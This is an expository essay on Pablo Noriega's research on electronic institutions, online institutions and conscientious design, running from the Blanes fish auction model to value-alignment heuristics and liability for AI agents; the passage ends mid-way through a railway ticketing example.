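# Pablo Noriega on socio-cognitive technical systems and conscientious design

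## Pablo Noriega, his co-authors and the ideas they started from

Pablo Noriega is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. He works on multiagent systems, in which several independent decision-makers, human or software, act and affect one another. Auctions and ride-hailing services such as Uber are examples. He has mostly studied the rules of these systems, and much less how the participants think. Since 2014 he and three co-authors, Harko Verhagen, Julian Padget and Mark d'Inverno, have written about "socio-cognitive technical systems", their name for online spaces in which people and software agents act together under rules. They have also proposed "conscientious design", a method for building the values of the people concerned into those rules. In both lines of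 work, they ask how such a system can be made to respect values such as fairness or privacy, and how anyone could check that it does.

### The fish market at Blanes

Noriega, an actuary by training, came to the IIIA in the 1990s on a Mexican research grant. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997), he studied the fish market of Blanes, a port on the Catalan coast, and used it as the model for a computer system. In fish auctions of this type, the auctioneer starts at a high price and calls lower ones until somebody bids.

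Noriega observed that the auction house, besides setting prices, holds everyone to stable conditions on how goods arrive and change hands, who may trade, how people behave in the hall and whether they honour their commitments. He thought online trade needed the same thing. In 1997 many businesses and consumers were still wary of trading over networks, and a trader represented by software had even more reason to be wary, since nobody could look inside the other side's software. Noriega therefore proposed to make agents accountable, however they were built, by limiting what they could do to one another. He called the environments that would do this "agent-mediated institutions". Each participant would deal with the institution through a "governor", a software component that keeps the participant's behaviour within the rules.

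Auctions were also practical for research because a bidder's actions are very simple but the decision behind them is hard. The bidder has very little time to weigh the goods, the likely resale price, the rivals and the remaining stock. The group built an electronic auction house and a tournament environment where anyone could plug in a software bidder and compare it with others under the same conditions.

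In his thesis acknowledgments, Noriega details what each colleague contributed. Carles Sierra, who supervised the thesis with Ramon López de Mántaras, took part in the conversation that produced the idea of using the fish market and worked on all the formal models that followed. Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Francisco Martín wrote the software; Noriega says he wrote none of it. Julian Padget began as an outside observer and supervised part of the programming, and his close questioning about the mechanics of bidding shaped Noriega's thinking about accountability. Enric Plaza influenced the project's terminology and direction through constant discussions with Noriega.

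Noriega and Sierra (1999), in *Auctions and Multi-agent Systems*, showed how the same notions could define institutions other than fish markets that had software participants. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, described MASFIT, a system that let remote buyers bid in several Catalan fish markets at once, in person or through software. Buyers in the hall bid as before, but could now lose a round to a remote buyer. Each software buyer had a governor, which the auction house controlled, and all the buyer's information passed through it. MASFIT worked and users were testing it, but its commercial launch still depended on the business plans of the firm that supplied the markets' equipment.

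### How an electronic institution works

By then the group had settled on the term "electronic institution" for the computational counterpart of an auction house, a hospital or a sports league. In 2012, *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues including Noriega, Sierra and Rodríguez-Aguilar, specified electronic institutions in full in Z, a mathematical notation for describing software.

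An electronic institution controls which of its participants' actions have an effect, but it has no access to their reasoning and is not designed to control it. Participants act only by sending messages within "scenes", which are meetings with fixed roles and a fixed order of conversation. The scenes form a network, so a buyer, for example, moves from registration to the auction and then to the accounts office.

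Noriega's later work repeatedly uses the terms "affordance" and "norm". An affordance is an action that a system makes possible for its participants, such as bidding by pressing a button. A norm is a rule that permits, requires, forbids or attaches consequences to an action, such as the rule that nobody may bid more than their credit. Without the button, a buyer cannot bid at all, whereas a norm applies to actions that participants are otherwise able to take.

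The fish auction, which d'Inverno and colleagues work through in detail, shows the parts in operation.

Participants first enter the market, which has seven roles: buyer, seller, auctioneer, buyers' administrator, sellers' administrator, accountant and supervisor. The auction scene allows one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers, each with a credit balance. The auctioneer may not also be a buyer or seller in the same auction.

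Once the scene is running, a message counts only if it fits the current point in the conversation. The auctioneer opens by offering a box of fish at a starting price, and a buyer may then commit to the box at the current price. A bid made before the opening or below the current price has no effect. If 200 milliseconds pass in silence, the price falls by a fixed step. The auctioneer may call the new price if it is above the seller's reserve price, and otherwise withdraws the box.

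When a bid arrives, the software compares the buyer's credit with the price. If the credit is sufficient, the scene moves to a point at which the auctioneer can declare the winner, and that declaration triggers two updates:

Credit := Credit − price

Benefit := Benefit + (FeePercentage × price)

"Benefit" is the auctioneer's accumulated profit. If a buyer with a credit of 200 buys a box for 60 in a market with a 5 per cent fee, the buyer's credit drops to 140 and the auctioneer's profit grows by 3. To leave the market, the buyer must then pass through the accounts office, because only buyers who have bought nothing can leave directly.

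The formal version simplifies the real market by leaving out ties, which make the auctioneer in the hall return to a higher price, and by treating buyers who bid beyond their credit more mildly. The software discards such a bid and continues the auction, while in the traditional market the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price and the bidder is sanctioned. A designer therefore has to choose whether to enforce a norm by preventing violations or by penalizing them.

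### The people behind the later work

The group that turned from auctions to values overlaps only partly with the one that built the Fishmarket. The author notes in *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) list Noriega as a tenured scientist at the IIIA whose recent work concerned value-driven policy-making. Verhagen, a senior lecturer at Stockholm University, has combined social science with research on software agents since the early 1990s, in social simulation and in studies of computer games. Some of the article's examples come from the multiplayer game *League of Legends*, on which Verhagen had published. Padget, a reader at the University of Bath, has worked since the mid-1990s on how to represent norms so that software can reason with them. The 2012 model had left this subject largely open, since it expressed the auction's rules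 as conditions on messages and had no separate language for norms.

D'Inverno is a professor of computer science at Goldsmiths, University of London, and has worked for decades on topics that combine AI with social science and the arts. He was the first author of the 2012 specification, and he and his colleagues acknowledge a Spanish grant that allowed him to spend a sabbatical at the IIIA. Sierra did not co-write the main papers on conscientious design, but he later developed a formal model of value alignment with other colleagues at the institute.

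### Four theories of institutions

Noriega recalls in his thesis that he was "re-inventing the wheel" when a friend, Néstor Duch Gary, sent him to the economist Douglass North. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues named four thinkers whose accounts of institutions they meant their own definition to reflect.

- John Searle, a philosopher, separated brute facts from institutional facts, which exist only because people accept a convention. A raised hand is a brute fact. In an auction hall it counts as a bid.
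- Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, the constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. This is the source of the requirement that every interaction be subject to rules.
- Herbert Simon, who worked on decision-making in economics and AI, treated an institution such as a market as an interface between individual decisions and a collective goal. The market lets people trade sprouts without any concern for how each of them decides.
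- Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that have governed shared resources such as pastures and fisheries for generations by rules of their own making. Noriega and colleagues draw on her scheme for writing rules down, ADICO, which states whom a rule addresses, what it demands or allows, under what conditions and with what sanction, and on her attention to the society around an institution.

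The first three accounts fit the fish auction closely. Searle explains why a message can transfer money, North why the credit limit binds buyers, and Simon why the software can ignore a bidder's motives. Ostrom's account fits less well, because her communities make and revise their own rules, whereas the buyers in the 2012 auction face rules that somebody else has fixed. The auction model does not cover who writes the rules, but that question becomes pressing once the rules are supposed to embody people's values.

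### Russell's problem and value-sensitive design

Electronic institutions gave designers a way to enforce rules, but left open which rules they should enforce. This hardly mattered for a fish market, because centuries of practice had settled its rules. It mattered more for social media and other online services, and by the middle of the 2010s Noriega and his co-authors were worried about how these services affected their users. In *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems* (2016), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues called on researchers in their field to take responsibility for such effects. They connected this call to two existing lines of thought.

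One of the ideas they started from was the value alignment problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had stated it in 2014 in the online magazine *Edge*. He proposed changing the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". This means that the system has to behave in accordance with those values and that somebody has to be able to show that it does.

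Russell meant AI in general. Noriega and his colleagues address a much smaller part of the problem, limited to online systems of the kind that grew out of electronic institutions. In such a system, every action that counts passes through an interface as a message and has a definite effect on a shared record. This makes the restricted problem manageable because there is something to inspect. In their 2023 paper they maintain that this version involves the same requirements as the full problem, but they have not yet explored whether their design rules carry over to other kinds of AI. An AI system whose important actions do not pass through such an interface would lack the feature that makes the restricted problem manageable.

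The other line of thought was value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed in the 1990s. According to the manifesto, it starts from the idea that designers build values into technology mostly without noticing, and that they ought to reflect on this while they are still designing. It divides the work into three investigations.

- The conceptual investigation identifies the values at stake and the stakeholders. These include indirect ones, whom the system affects although they never use it.
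- The empirical investigation uses the methods of the social sciences and humanities to find out how people actually understand and apply those values.
- The technical investigation examines what role values play in the technology and how to implement the ones that the other two investigations have identified.

Suppose a port wants to open its fish auction to remote bidders. A conceptual investigation might list fair prices and buyers' privacy among the values, and local restaurants and boat crews among the stakeholders. Interviews could then reveal that buyers in the hall think it unfair to bid against someone they cannot see. The technical question would be whether to show remote bidders' names on the display board, which would make the auction more open but give those bidders somewhat less privacy.

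Noriega and colleagues adopted the aim and most of this outlook. In their 2021 article, they object that value-sensitive design asks designers to consider first what is right and then what is good. They argue that this invites disputes over how to rank values and gives little help in choosing a small core set or in deciding which part of a design each value concerns. In response, they proposed conscientious design, which groups values under thoroughness, mindfulness and responsibility and puts them into effect through norms that software can enforce. They called this strategy narrower than value-sensitive design and complementary to it. That seems fair, since a designer who uses it still needs empirical work to learn what the stakeholders value.

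### The main papers

- 2014 (in print 2015): Noriega, Padget and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Socio-Cognitive Technical Systems*, characterise the class of systems and propose a research agenda for it.
- 2016 (in print 2017): *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems* introduces the design method.
- Undated: *Anchoring Online Institutions* uses Uber to illustrate the definitions; it was "in press" in 2021 and still so in the 2023 paper.
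- 2021: *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, in *IEEE Internet Computing*, is a short account of the method for practitioners.
- 2022: Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2022), in *Design Heuristics for Ethical Online Institutions*, work through the design of an online ticketing service.
- 2022: a workshop paper, which CSAuthors, on its page *Pablo Noriega*, lists among his publications, takes value alignment into public policy by way of agent-based simulation.
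- 2023: *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* sets out the assumptions under which alignment becomes measurable.
- Later: Noriega continues the work on values and governance in papers with Enric Plaza and with Pompeu Casanovas, a legal scholar.

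## What a socio-cognitive technical system is and how it is governed

The fish auction belongs to a much larger class of systems, which Noriega, Padget, Verhagen and d'Inverno first tried to define in 2014. Their examples included multiplayer games, electronic markets, crowdsourcing projects and online dispute resolution. In all of these, people or programs interact through technology to do something none of them could do alone. Noriega and his co-authors took the term "socio-cognitive technical system" from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. He held that anyone who builds such a system has to understand features of the human social mind such as commitment, trust and power.

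### The six conditions

For Noriega and colleagues, a multiagent system belongs to the class if it meets six conditions.

- A.1, system: it consists of a social space and the agents who act in it, with a boundary between inside and outside.
- A.2, agents: they may be people or software, and they may have different motives and work for different principals. They decide by some internal model that takes the others into account, but the system has no access to it. They are not necessarily competent or benevolent.
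- A.3, persistence: the space can change through the agents' actions or through events that the system causes or admits.
- A.4, perceivable: all interaction passes through technology that is part of the system, and nothing else has any effect there.
- A.5, openness: agents come and go, and neither the system nor the other agents know in advance who will be active.
- A.6, constrained: the space contains norms or conventions that agents are supposed to follow.

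Condition A.2 has the largest consequences for governance. As in the earlier electronic institutions, the rules have to apply to what participants do, not what they think. A buyer who bids beyond their credit may be careless, confused or dishonest, and the credit check in the fish auction treats all three alike. The exception is software that the designers supply, such as the computer-controlled characters in a game. The designers know how it makes decisions, and the system is responsible for how it behaves.

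### From socio-cognitive technical system to online institution

In their 2016 manifesto, Noriega and colleagues renamed these systems "hybrid online social systems". They kept the six conditions almost word for word, and A.1 still begins with the old name. The only substantive change is in A.4. The 2014 version said that, as far as the system is concerned, agents have no direct dealings outside it, and that such dealings have no effect in the system. The manifesto keeps only the second claim, which is more realistic because two players of an online game can always telephone each other.

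The current name, "online institution", came with a new definition. In their 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues require an online institution to be open, hybrid, online, regulated and situated in a particular social and technical setting. It must also have a single state, the same for every participant, which only recognised actions and events can change. The definition includes two further assumptions, which are called stances. Under the dialogical stance, every interaction is a message that performs an act, such as bidding or promising, and passes through the institution's interface. Under the observability stance, the state at any moment is a finite set of observable facts.

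The authors also give the state a mathematical form. At time t it is a point

s_t ∈ S = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where each D is the set of values that one recorded item can take. In online chess, the items would include the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is and the time left on each clock. Actions and events are partial functions on S, which means that each of them turns certain states into new ones and is undefined for the rest. Moving a knight from g1 to f3, for example, is defined only for positions in which the rules allow it.

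The 2014 and 2023 definitions cover different systems, although a footnote suggests that "online institution" is a third name for the same thing, since it says that online institutions were previously called by the two older names. The two most conspicuous additions in 2023 were not new, because the 2014 paper already described a shared state and A.4 already required all interaction to pass through the system. But the 2014 paper used the shared state to help explain how such systems work, whereas under the 2023 definition a system must have one to count as an online institution. A.6 also asks only for norms that participants are supposed to follow, while an online institution must enforce its constraints on all interactions. A mailing list with an unenforced rule of courtesy could therefore meet the 2014 conditions without being an online institution.

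Online institutions are therefore a narrower class, which Noriega and Plaza treat in *Four Settings and a Proposal* as a refinement of hybrid online social systems. Narrowing the class ensures that there is an inspectable record, which their restricted version of Russell's problem requires.

### World, institution and technology

Noriega and his co-authors describe every socio-cognitive technical system from three sides, called W, I and T. W is the part of the real world that matters to the system. T is the technology that runs it. I is the institution, which contains a model of the relevant part of the world, including its physical limits, and a model of the artificial rules. For a ride-hailing service, the first model might include the time a car needs to cross town, and the second a rule about which drivers may accept a ride.

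In the 2014 account, three relations connect these parts. The later papers split each relation into two directions, making six. Noriega and colleagues explain them roughly as follows in their 2021 article.

- Between world and institution: designers *abstract* from the world just enough detail for the rules to work with. In the other direction, they *ground* institutional facts by giving them consequences in the world, as when a passenger's rating affects which driver Uber selects.
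- Between institution and technology: the rules *specify* what the software must do, and the software *implements* them.
- Between world and technology: participants' actions and outside events enter as *input*, and the results return to the participants as *output*.

Online chess, an example used by Noriega and his co-authors, illustrates these relations. Suppose White drags a knight from g1 to f3. In the world, a hand moves on a screen. The interface turns the movement into a message (input), and the server checks that, under the programmed rules, it is White's turn, a knight may move that way, and White still has time. The server then updates the stored position. In the institution, the knight now stands on f3 and Black is to move. Both screens show the new position (output), and Black's clock starts.

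Noriega and colleagues describe this as three parallel changes of state, each with its own test. The action must be feasible in the world, processable by the technology and admissible under the rules. If White's connection fails, the move may be legal, but the server has nothing to process. If White tries to move the knight like a bishop, the message arrives but the move is inadmissible. In both cases the game stays as it was, as it does if White tells Black the move over the telephone.

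The authors add that while participants operate the technology, it also has some control over them through what it shows them.

### Cohesiveness, integrity and compatibility

The three parts can fail to fit together, and the 2023 paper defines three properties that a working online institution needs.

An institution is cohesive if its three parts are isomorphic with respect to actions and events. Each recognised action in the world has a counterpart in the rules and in the software, and when the state of one part changes, the other two change accordingly. If a programming error let chess players castle out of check, the server would store a position that the rules do not allow, and the players could no longer tell which position was the real one. Commitments made in the institution can also fail to match what happens in the world. The 2014 paper therefore requires that participants be entitled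 and able to fulfil in the world what they promise in the institution. If buyers at an auction cannot pay, the institution records sales that are valid under its rules but are never completed.

Integrity protects the institution from interference. Noriega and colleagues list four requirements for it: only admitted participants get an interface, the interfaces work correctly, nothing corrupts the data, and no information enters or leaves except what the institution requests, admits or emits. Without integrity, a stranger could play under someone else's name, or a fault could erase a move that both players had seen.

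Compatibility requires the institution to comply with the technical standards, laws, and social and economic practices around it. A remote fish auction could be cohesive and secure and still fail because the courts did not recognise electronic bids as binding or buyers refused to pay for fish they had not seen.

Even an institution with all three properties cannot detect every violation of its rules. A chess player who secretly copies moves from a program on a second computer makes only legal moves and sends them through the proper interface. Under A.2, the site cannot access the player's reasoning, so it can forbid the practice but has to infer violations from the moves.

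### Where the boundary runs

W is only a fragment of reality, and in the 2014 paper the rules determine where it ends. A change in the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro, for example, belongs to Amazon's world only if customers can pay in either currency. This makes the boundary precise, but it has little to do with how much an event matters to the people involved. A seller who buys stock in euros may raise prices after such a change even on a site that trades only in dollars. The site would record the new prices but not the reason for them.

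The rules also determine what effect a message has once it is inside the system. The 2021 article describes an Uber customer who signals through the app that a pick-up is not taking place. If a driver is about to arrive, the system ignores the signal; otherwise it may notify the customer that another driver is on the way. The response depends on the institutional state, which includes the driver's recorded location. The system relies only on this record, so if it wrongly shows a driver about to arrive, the system ignores a true complaint, even though the customer can see the error.

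The hardest of their cases is a television game show in which participants may form coalitions and cast a collective vote. Noriega and colleagues see two ways of handling it. The designer can provide an interface for collective votes and leave open how participants reach agreement, in which case any promises and threats behind a vote remain outside the system. Or the designer can regulate how coalitions form and have the system mediate every step. This brings the official negotiation inside the system, but participants can still settle the matter over dinner and then go through the official steps. A designer can therefore extend the system's boundary to regulate more, but some of what shapes participants' decisions will always lie outside it.

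### The authors' doubts about their own framework

In 2014, Noriega and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. The first concerns the tools. A designer builds a system of this kind with a metamodel, which is a set of languages and data structures for describing such systems, and usually with software that runs the result. They name seven such frameworks, including the one Noriega's group had developed for electronic institutions. In their experience, all seven suffer from a "procrustean curse", after the robber of Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed. Designers who use one of these frameworks have to force their system into the features it offers.

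More specialised frameworks might help, perhaps one for games and another for markets. But then shooters and role-playing games might need separate frameworks, and the authors had no evidence on how far to divide them. They also could not say whether a single framework for everything would be an advantage.

The second doubt is that the argument may be circular. The paper lists ten features that a designer needs to model most of these systems, including roles, norms, activities and ways of measuring performance. Its evidence is that the features appear in the authors' examples and that the seven frameworks can express most of the features. But the authors chose the examples with their own idea of the class in mind, and researchers with similar interests built the frameworks, so the list is likely to confirm that idea. The authors concede this and say that only a serious survey of existing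 systems would remove the problem. The 2016 manifesto still lists that survey as future work.

They also admit that they had treated the systems as static, which they call "wholly inappropriate" for observing and designing real ones. The later requirement of compatibility partly answers this objection, because laws and habits change and an institution that once complied with them may stop complying.

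### Agents outside any institution

All of this assumes a boundary with somebody in charge of what crosses it. This assumption does not hold for AI agents that act on a user's behalf across the internet. A travel assistant may deal with an airline, a booking site and a bank within a minute. Each may be a well-run online institution with its own rules and records, but none of them covers the whole trip. If the assistant books a flight for Tuesday and a room from Thursday, all three institutions' records are in order even though the traveller has no room for the first two nights.

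Noriega and Plaza discuss such agents in the last of their four settings, "agency in the wild", after three that deal with designing, modelling and testing value-aligned systems. They distinguish delegated from un-delegated agency. In delegated agency, a user authorises the agent to act for them and is therefore responsible for the effects. In un-delegated agency, the agent does something consequential that neither its user nor its supplier explicitly told it to do, and it answers to no principal. Someone then has to work out how much responsibility the builder, the supplier and the user each bear.

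Their proposal comes from the insurance industry and treats risk as a combination of hazard, impact and likelihood. Before any harm occurs, the people responsible should separate the risks by source, limit what the agent can do and whom it can deal with, agree who is liable for what, and take out insurance. Regulation and research into new hazards should make harm less likely. For the travel assistant, a credit limit would prevent ruinous bookings.

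A credit limit does not stop the assistant from booking a holiday flat that a booking site lists but that does not exist. Measures taken after such harm include freezing credit lines or disabling some of the assistant's functions, finding the cause, estimating the damage and compensating the victim. Finding the cause means establishing whether somebody misused the assistant or something malfunctioned, and whether the fault lay with the assistant or the booking site.

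Noriega and Plaza concede that liability may still be "extremely difficult" to establish when an autonomous agent causes moral harm, that the principal may be unclear even with delegation, and that enforcement of any new legislation is doubtful.

### Noriega's view of AI risk

Noriega and Casanovas take the same approach in a broader paper about AI risk, *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, where they call for equanimity. They regard human extinction through AI as a latent risk, enormously harmful but very unlikely at present, and recommend using ordinary risk management for more imminent dangers. They take the low probability from their reading of Stuart Russell rather than estimating it themselves. The imminent risks fall into three kinds.

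| Kind of risk | Where it comes from | Strategy | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial | Long-term growth in computing power, investment and use of AI | Vigilant | Observatories that monitor the impact of AI |
| Disruptive | Unexpected breakthroughs or events, such as the arrival of ChatGPT | Reactive | Safety practices from health care, energy or finance |
| Fundamental | The autonomy of AI systems themselves | Preventive | Systems designed to avoid stated risks |

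The division into three kinds of risk copies the way statisticians split a time series into a trend, sudden interventions and a residual. To support it, the authors compare the Dow Jones index with an index of a hundred large companies that invest in AI, from June 2014 to June 2024, and find the same components in both. This is weak evidence about risk, because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and a company's price can rise while its products harm people who are not its customers. The analogy is also loose for fundamental risk, which matters most to the authors. A residual is whatever remains after the trend and the interventions are removed, whereas fundamental risk is supposed to have a definite cause, autonomy. The three kinds are still a reasonable way to sort countermeasures.

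To address fundamental risk, Noriega and Casanovas propose "risk-bound" systems, which can be objectively assessed on how well they avoid a stated risk. They argue that anyone who can build systems aligned with explicit values can also build these, because avoiding a particular harm can be treated as a value. The argument is sound but covers only stated risks, and an un-delegated action is troublesome largely because nobody foresaw it.

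### Does the answer suffice for today's agents?

The most recent work addresses autonomy directly. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, rank AI systems on five levels:

1. narrow tasks, such as those of a robot vacuum cleaner;
2. many coordinated tasks with one fixed goal, such as scheduling an airline's fleet;
3. competence that extends beyond a single domain, as with the game-playing program AlphaZero;
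4. socially complex actions in the real world;
5. artificial general intelligence, which they consider purely theoretical.

They place self-driving cars on the fourth level, with language models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and say these systems can perform tasks their designers did not explicitly foresee.

This description makes it hard to separate delegated from un-delegated agency. A user who tells an agent to "sort out my trip" has authorised a result and left the steps to the agent. Because nobody explicitly instructed most of those steps, much of the agent's ordinary work would count as un-delegated on a strict reading. A looser reading would make the user responsible for steps they could not have predicted. A scale by Feng and colleagues, which Casanovas and Noriega also describe, may be more useful for questions of liability. It ranks agents by the user's role, from an operator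 who makes the decisions to an observer who only watches, and so records how much the user controlled.

Casanovas and Noriega reject making AI systems legal persons, which could be liable in their own right, as companies are. They prefer to adapt existing legal concepts such as agency, harm and liability. An expert group appointed by the European Commission came to a similar view in 2019, on the grounds that one can generally trace harm from autonomous technology to existing persons or companies. But tracing harm requires rules and institutions, and Casanovas and Noriega report that in its 2025 work programme the Commission abandoned a directive on AI liability that it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have set uniform rules for some claims over damage involving AI.

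The answer is probably good enough for an agent with an identifiable user, limited powers and losses that an insurer can estimate. Credit limits, contracts and insurance already work for human agents, and they can be useful for software agents too. The answer is not enough for agents that pursue broad goals across many services, whose mistakes may not show up in any single record, or whose operators are unknown or beyond the reach of a court. Compensation also comes too late when the harm is irreversible.

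Noriega and Plaza hint at a more ambitious solution, which is to design regulated online environments that enclose AI agents so that they are no longer "in the wild". This would restore the conditions under which online institutions work: an interface, enforceable rules and a common state. The services an agent uses would have to share those rules and part of their records, and the environment would protect only against agents that cannot act outside it.

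## Conscientious design: from stakeholders' values to system rules

An online institution can enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones. In their 2016 manifesto, Noriega and his co-authors proposed conscientious design in response to faults they saw in existing online services.

### The faults behind the method

Noriega and colleagues call these faults "unawareness problems" and name three: hidden agency, too little power for stakeholders, and a lack of social empathy.

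A system has hidden agency if its owner or someone else can exploit its functions or side effects without the users being fully aware of it, whether or not the designer intended this. One example is the dating site OkCupid. Researchers collected personal and intimate data on 70,000 of its users and put it online for anyone to download. They published no real names, but the user names could easily lead back to real people. They left out the profile pictures only to save space. With the pictures, anyone could have used face-recognition software to find the same people on other social media.

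OkCupid had the data removed for violating copyright. The authors also treat the case as an example of stakeholders having too little power, because it is unclear what say the users had in the removal. The people whose private lives were on display depended on the company to use its own legal remedy.

The paper illustrates a lack of social empathy with memorial pages on Facebook. A large turnout at a funeral comforts the bereaved, while a small one can make them doubt whether others take their grief seriously. But few people see the turnout, and the funeral is soon over. A memorial page shows everyone how many likes and comments it has received, so mourners whose page attracts little attention know that others see this too.

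In the memorial case, nobody concealed anything or misused data. The counters worked as intended, and a designer who was not thinking about mourners could easily have missed the problem. Noriega and colleagues connect such cases to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. The dilemma is that by the time people understand a technology's side effects, it may be too late to control them. This is a reason to consider values before building anything and to keep checking afterwards, since some harms only become visible in use.

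### Thoroughness, mindfulness and responsibility

The method sorts values into three categories, which the manifesto defines as follows.

- Thoroughness: the system is technically correct. Its designers have identified the requirements properly and implemented them faithfully.
- Mindfulness: users can find out what the system is like and adapt it to their needs. This includes attention to side effects and leaving out unnecessary affordances.
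- Responsibility: the system does right by its users and by society. This covers transparency, accountability, fairness and a proper allocation of risk.

For a dating site, thoroughness might mean that strangers cannot collect profiles automatically, mindfulness might mean that users know who can read their answers, and responsibility might mean that somebody is liable if the answers leak. None of the three definitions mentions social empathy, although the manifesto lists it elsewhere as a value to explore.

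Value-sensitive design asks designers to identify stakeholders and their values. In their 2021 article, Noriega and colleagues say their method adds a focus on the rules that govern interactions and a systematic way to divide the analysis by stakeholder, context and time. The nine contexts, which come from the WIT pattern, are the six relations between world, institution and technology, and the system's legal, technological and social compatibility with its surroundings. A designer who considers privacy in each context has to ask, for example, what an app collects as input and what the law allows it to keep.

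The categories themselves have not been stable. Several values have changed place from one paper to the next, and sometimes within a paper.

| Value | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Responsibility in the definition, mindfulness in an example | Mindfulness | Responsibility for a railway company, mindfulness for its passengers |
| No hidden agency | Mindfulness | Responsibility | Not classified |
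| Accountability | Responsibility | Responsibility | Responsibility for the company, mindfulness for passengers |
| Prestige | Not classified | Not classified | Responsibility in the definition, mindfulness in the example |
| Return on investment | Not classified | Not classified | Mindfulness |

Some of this variation makes sense. In 2022, Noriega and colleagues compared mindfulness to the values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz says have a personal focus, and responsibility to those with a social focus. On that reading, passengers who want privacy are looking after themselves, whereas a company that protects their privacy is meeting an obligation to others. Return on investment would then count as mindfulness because it is in the company's own interest. But in the same paper they describe mindfulness as awareness of human needs and impacts that designers often overlook, which doesn't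 fit return on investment because companies seldom overlook it. The distinction between personal and social focus also doesn't explain why "no hidden agency" moved.

Noriega and colleagues mapped the ethical principles of the European Union's expert group on AI and of the engineers' association IEEE onto their categories. They found that one principle could fall under several categories, and they called this overlap a "notable benefit". They explain the purpose more fully in an earlier draft of the 2021 article, which presents the categories as a frame for debate that should help designers see where values reinforce one another, where they conflict and where something is missing.

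This defence works well when the categories serve as prompts, because a team that argues about whether privacy belongs under mindfulness or responsibility has at least discussed privacy. It works less well when the categories carry scores. The 2022 paper suggests that stakeholders can combine their satisfaction with individual values into a score for each category, and then negotiate over the categories. If they are dissatisfied with privacy, the score falls for whichever category contains it, so the choice of category can affect the negotiation.

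### Eleven heuristics, one procedure

The 2022 paper sets out eleven heuristics for making values "operational", which means turning an intuitive idea such as fairness into something designers can build into a system and check. Eight of the heuristics form a sequence of five steps.

1. Choose the values. Each direct stakeholder (owner, engineer and users) states an ultimate goal, the terminal values that justify it and the instrumental values that guide how to pursue it. The choice depends on the field of application, the stakeholder and the context. The three categories serve as a check for gaps.
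2. Interpret them as means and ends. The stakeholder who chose a value takes the lead in describing what would promote it and what its achievement would look like. They also agree on observable features and on thresholds of satisfaction.
3. Represent them in the system. The engineer can turn a value into norms or standard procedures, into affordances, or into information that may influence what users decide.
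4. Assess the result. Each stakeholder rates how well the observable features satisfy each value and combines the ratings into one overall judgement.
5. Revise. If somebody is dissatisfied, the stakeholders go back through the steps until they find what to change.

The other three heuristics apply throughout. The process repeats for as long as the system exists, all direct stakeholders take part, and they sketch at the start how they would judge success. The idea of continual revision comes from total quality management, the approach to industrial production associated with W. Edwards Deming.

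A stakeholder may assess a value by ranking outcomes from unacceptable to very satisfactory instead of using a number. Some values may not need monitoring. For example, if the software strictly enforces a rule that secures accountability, the owner can consider that value satisfied before the system opens.

### Easyrider

Noriega and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Easyrider, an invented online service through which a railway company sells tickets. The passengers are human, and the travel agencies are software agents that buy tickets from the company and resell them. The company wants to fill its trains, the passengers want tickets, and the agencies want a profitable business.

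The paper follows four values from interpretation to threshold.

| Value and holder | End | Some of the means | What to observe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility (passengers) | Last-minute purchases are possible | Later deadlines, ticket machines at stations | Tickets sold close to departure | More than 10% of sales |
| Accountability and transparency (users and company) | Proof of what happened | Reports of transactions | Reports of each type | At least all that the law requires |
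| Support for the Sustainable Development Goals (company) | More people take the train | Marketing campaigns | Awareness of the benefits of trains | An increase |
| Adequate return on investment (company) | Well-filled carriages | Attractive fares, easy purchase | Occupancy | 60 to 80% of seats in a carriage |

A norm or a new affordance can add flexibility to the system. A norm may allow passengers to buy and return tickets until five minutes before departure. Ticket machines at the station would provide a new affordance, but they cost money, need their own rules and may require devices for checking printed tickets. The company decides whether they are worth installing.

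The upper limit on occupancy can serve both the company, which wants full trains, and the passengers, who are uncomfortable in completely full ones. The distribution of empty seats also matters. A few passengers crowded together at the back of a carriage are badly served, but a group of friends may be happy to sit together. The authors therefore suggest ranking combinations of density and seating instead of only counting seats.

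Both numerical thresholds are questionable because each is a proxy for something it does not measure. Many passengers value being able to buy late, even if they don't often do so. If everyone can buy until the last minute but only 8 per cent do, the service misses the target although it is as flexible as before. The share of late purchases could also rise for a bad reason, such as the website repeatedly failing and people having to buy at the station.

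Occupancy is an equally imprecise measure of return on investment. If 70 passengers in a 100-seat carriage pay €10 each, they meet the occupancy target and bring in €700, while 55 passengers paying €20 each would miss the target but bring in €1,100. The paper gives these figures only as examples, and a real railway would probably add fares and costs. But the choice of observable feature still largely determines what counts as success in the finished system.

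The table of stakeholders' values in the same paper illustrates how the check for gaps might work. Of the values listed for the company, passengers and agencies, only conviviality on the train is labelled as thoroughness, and it has little to do with technical quality. None of the passengers' values is labelled as responsibility. These gaps may not be mistakes, since the table is partial and the engineer looks after technical quality separately, but they are the kind that the categories should lead a team to discuss.

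### When the railway and its passengers disagree

Suppose the company has sold 64 of the 100 seats in a carriage. Ten minutes before departure, seven passengers return their tickets, as the norm allows, and nobody else buys them. The norm has given passengers the flexibility they wanted, but the train leaves with 57 passengers, below the company's minimum.

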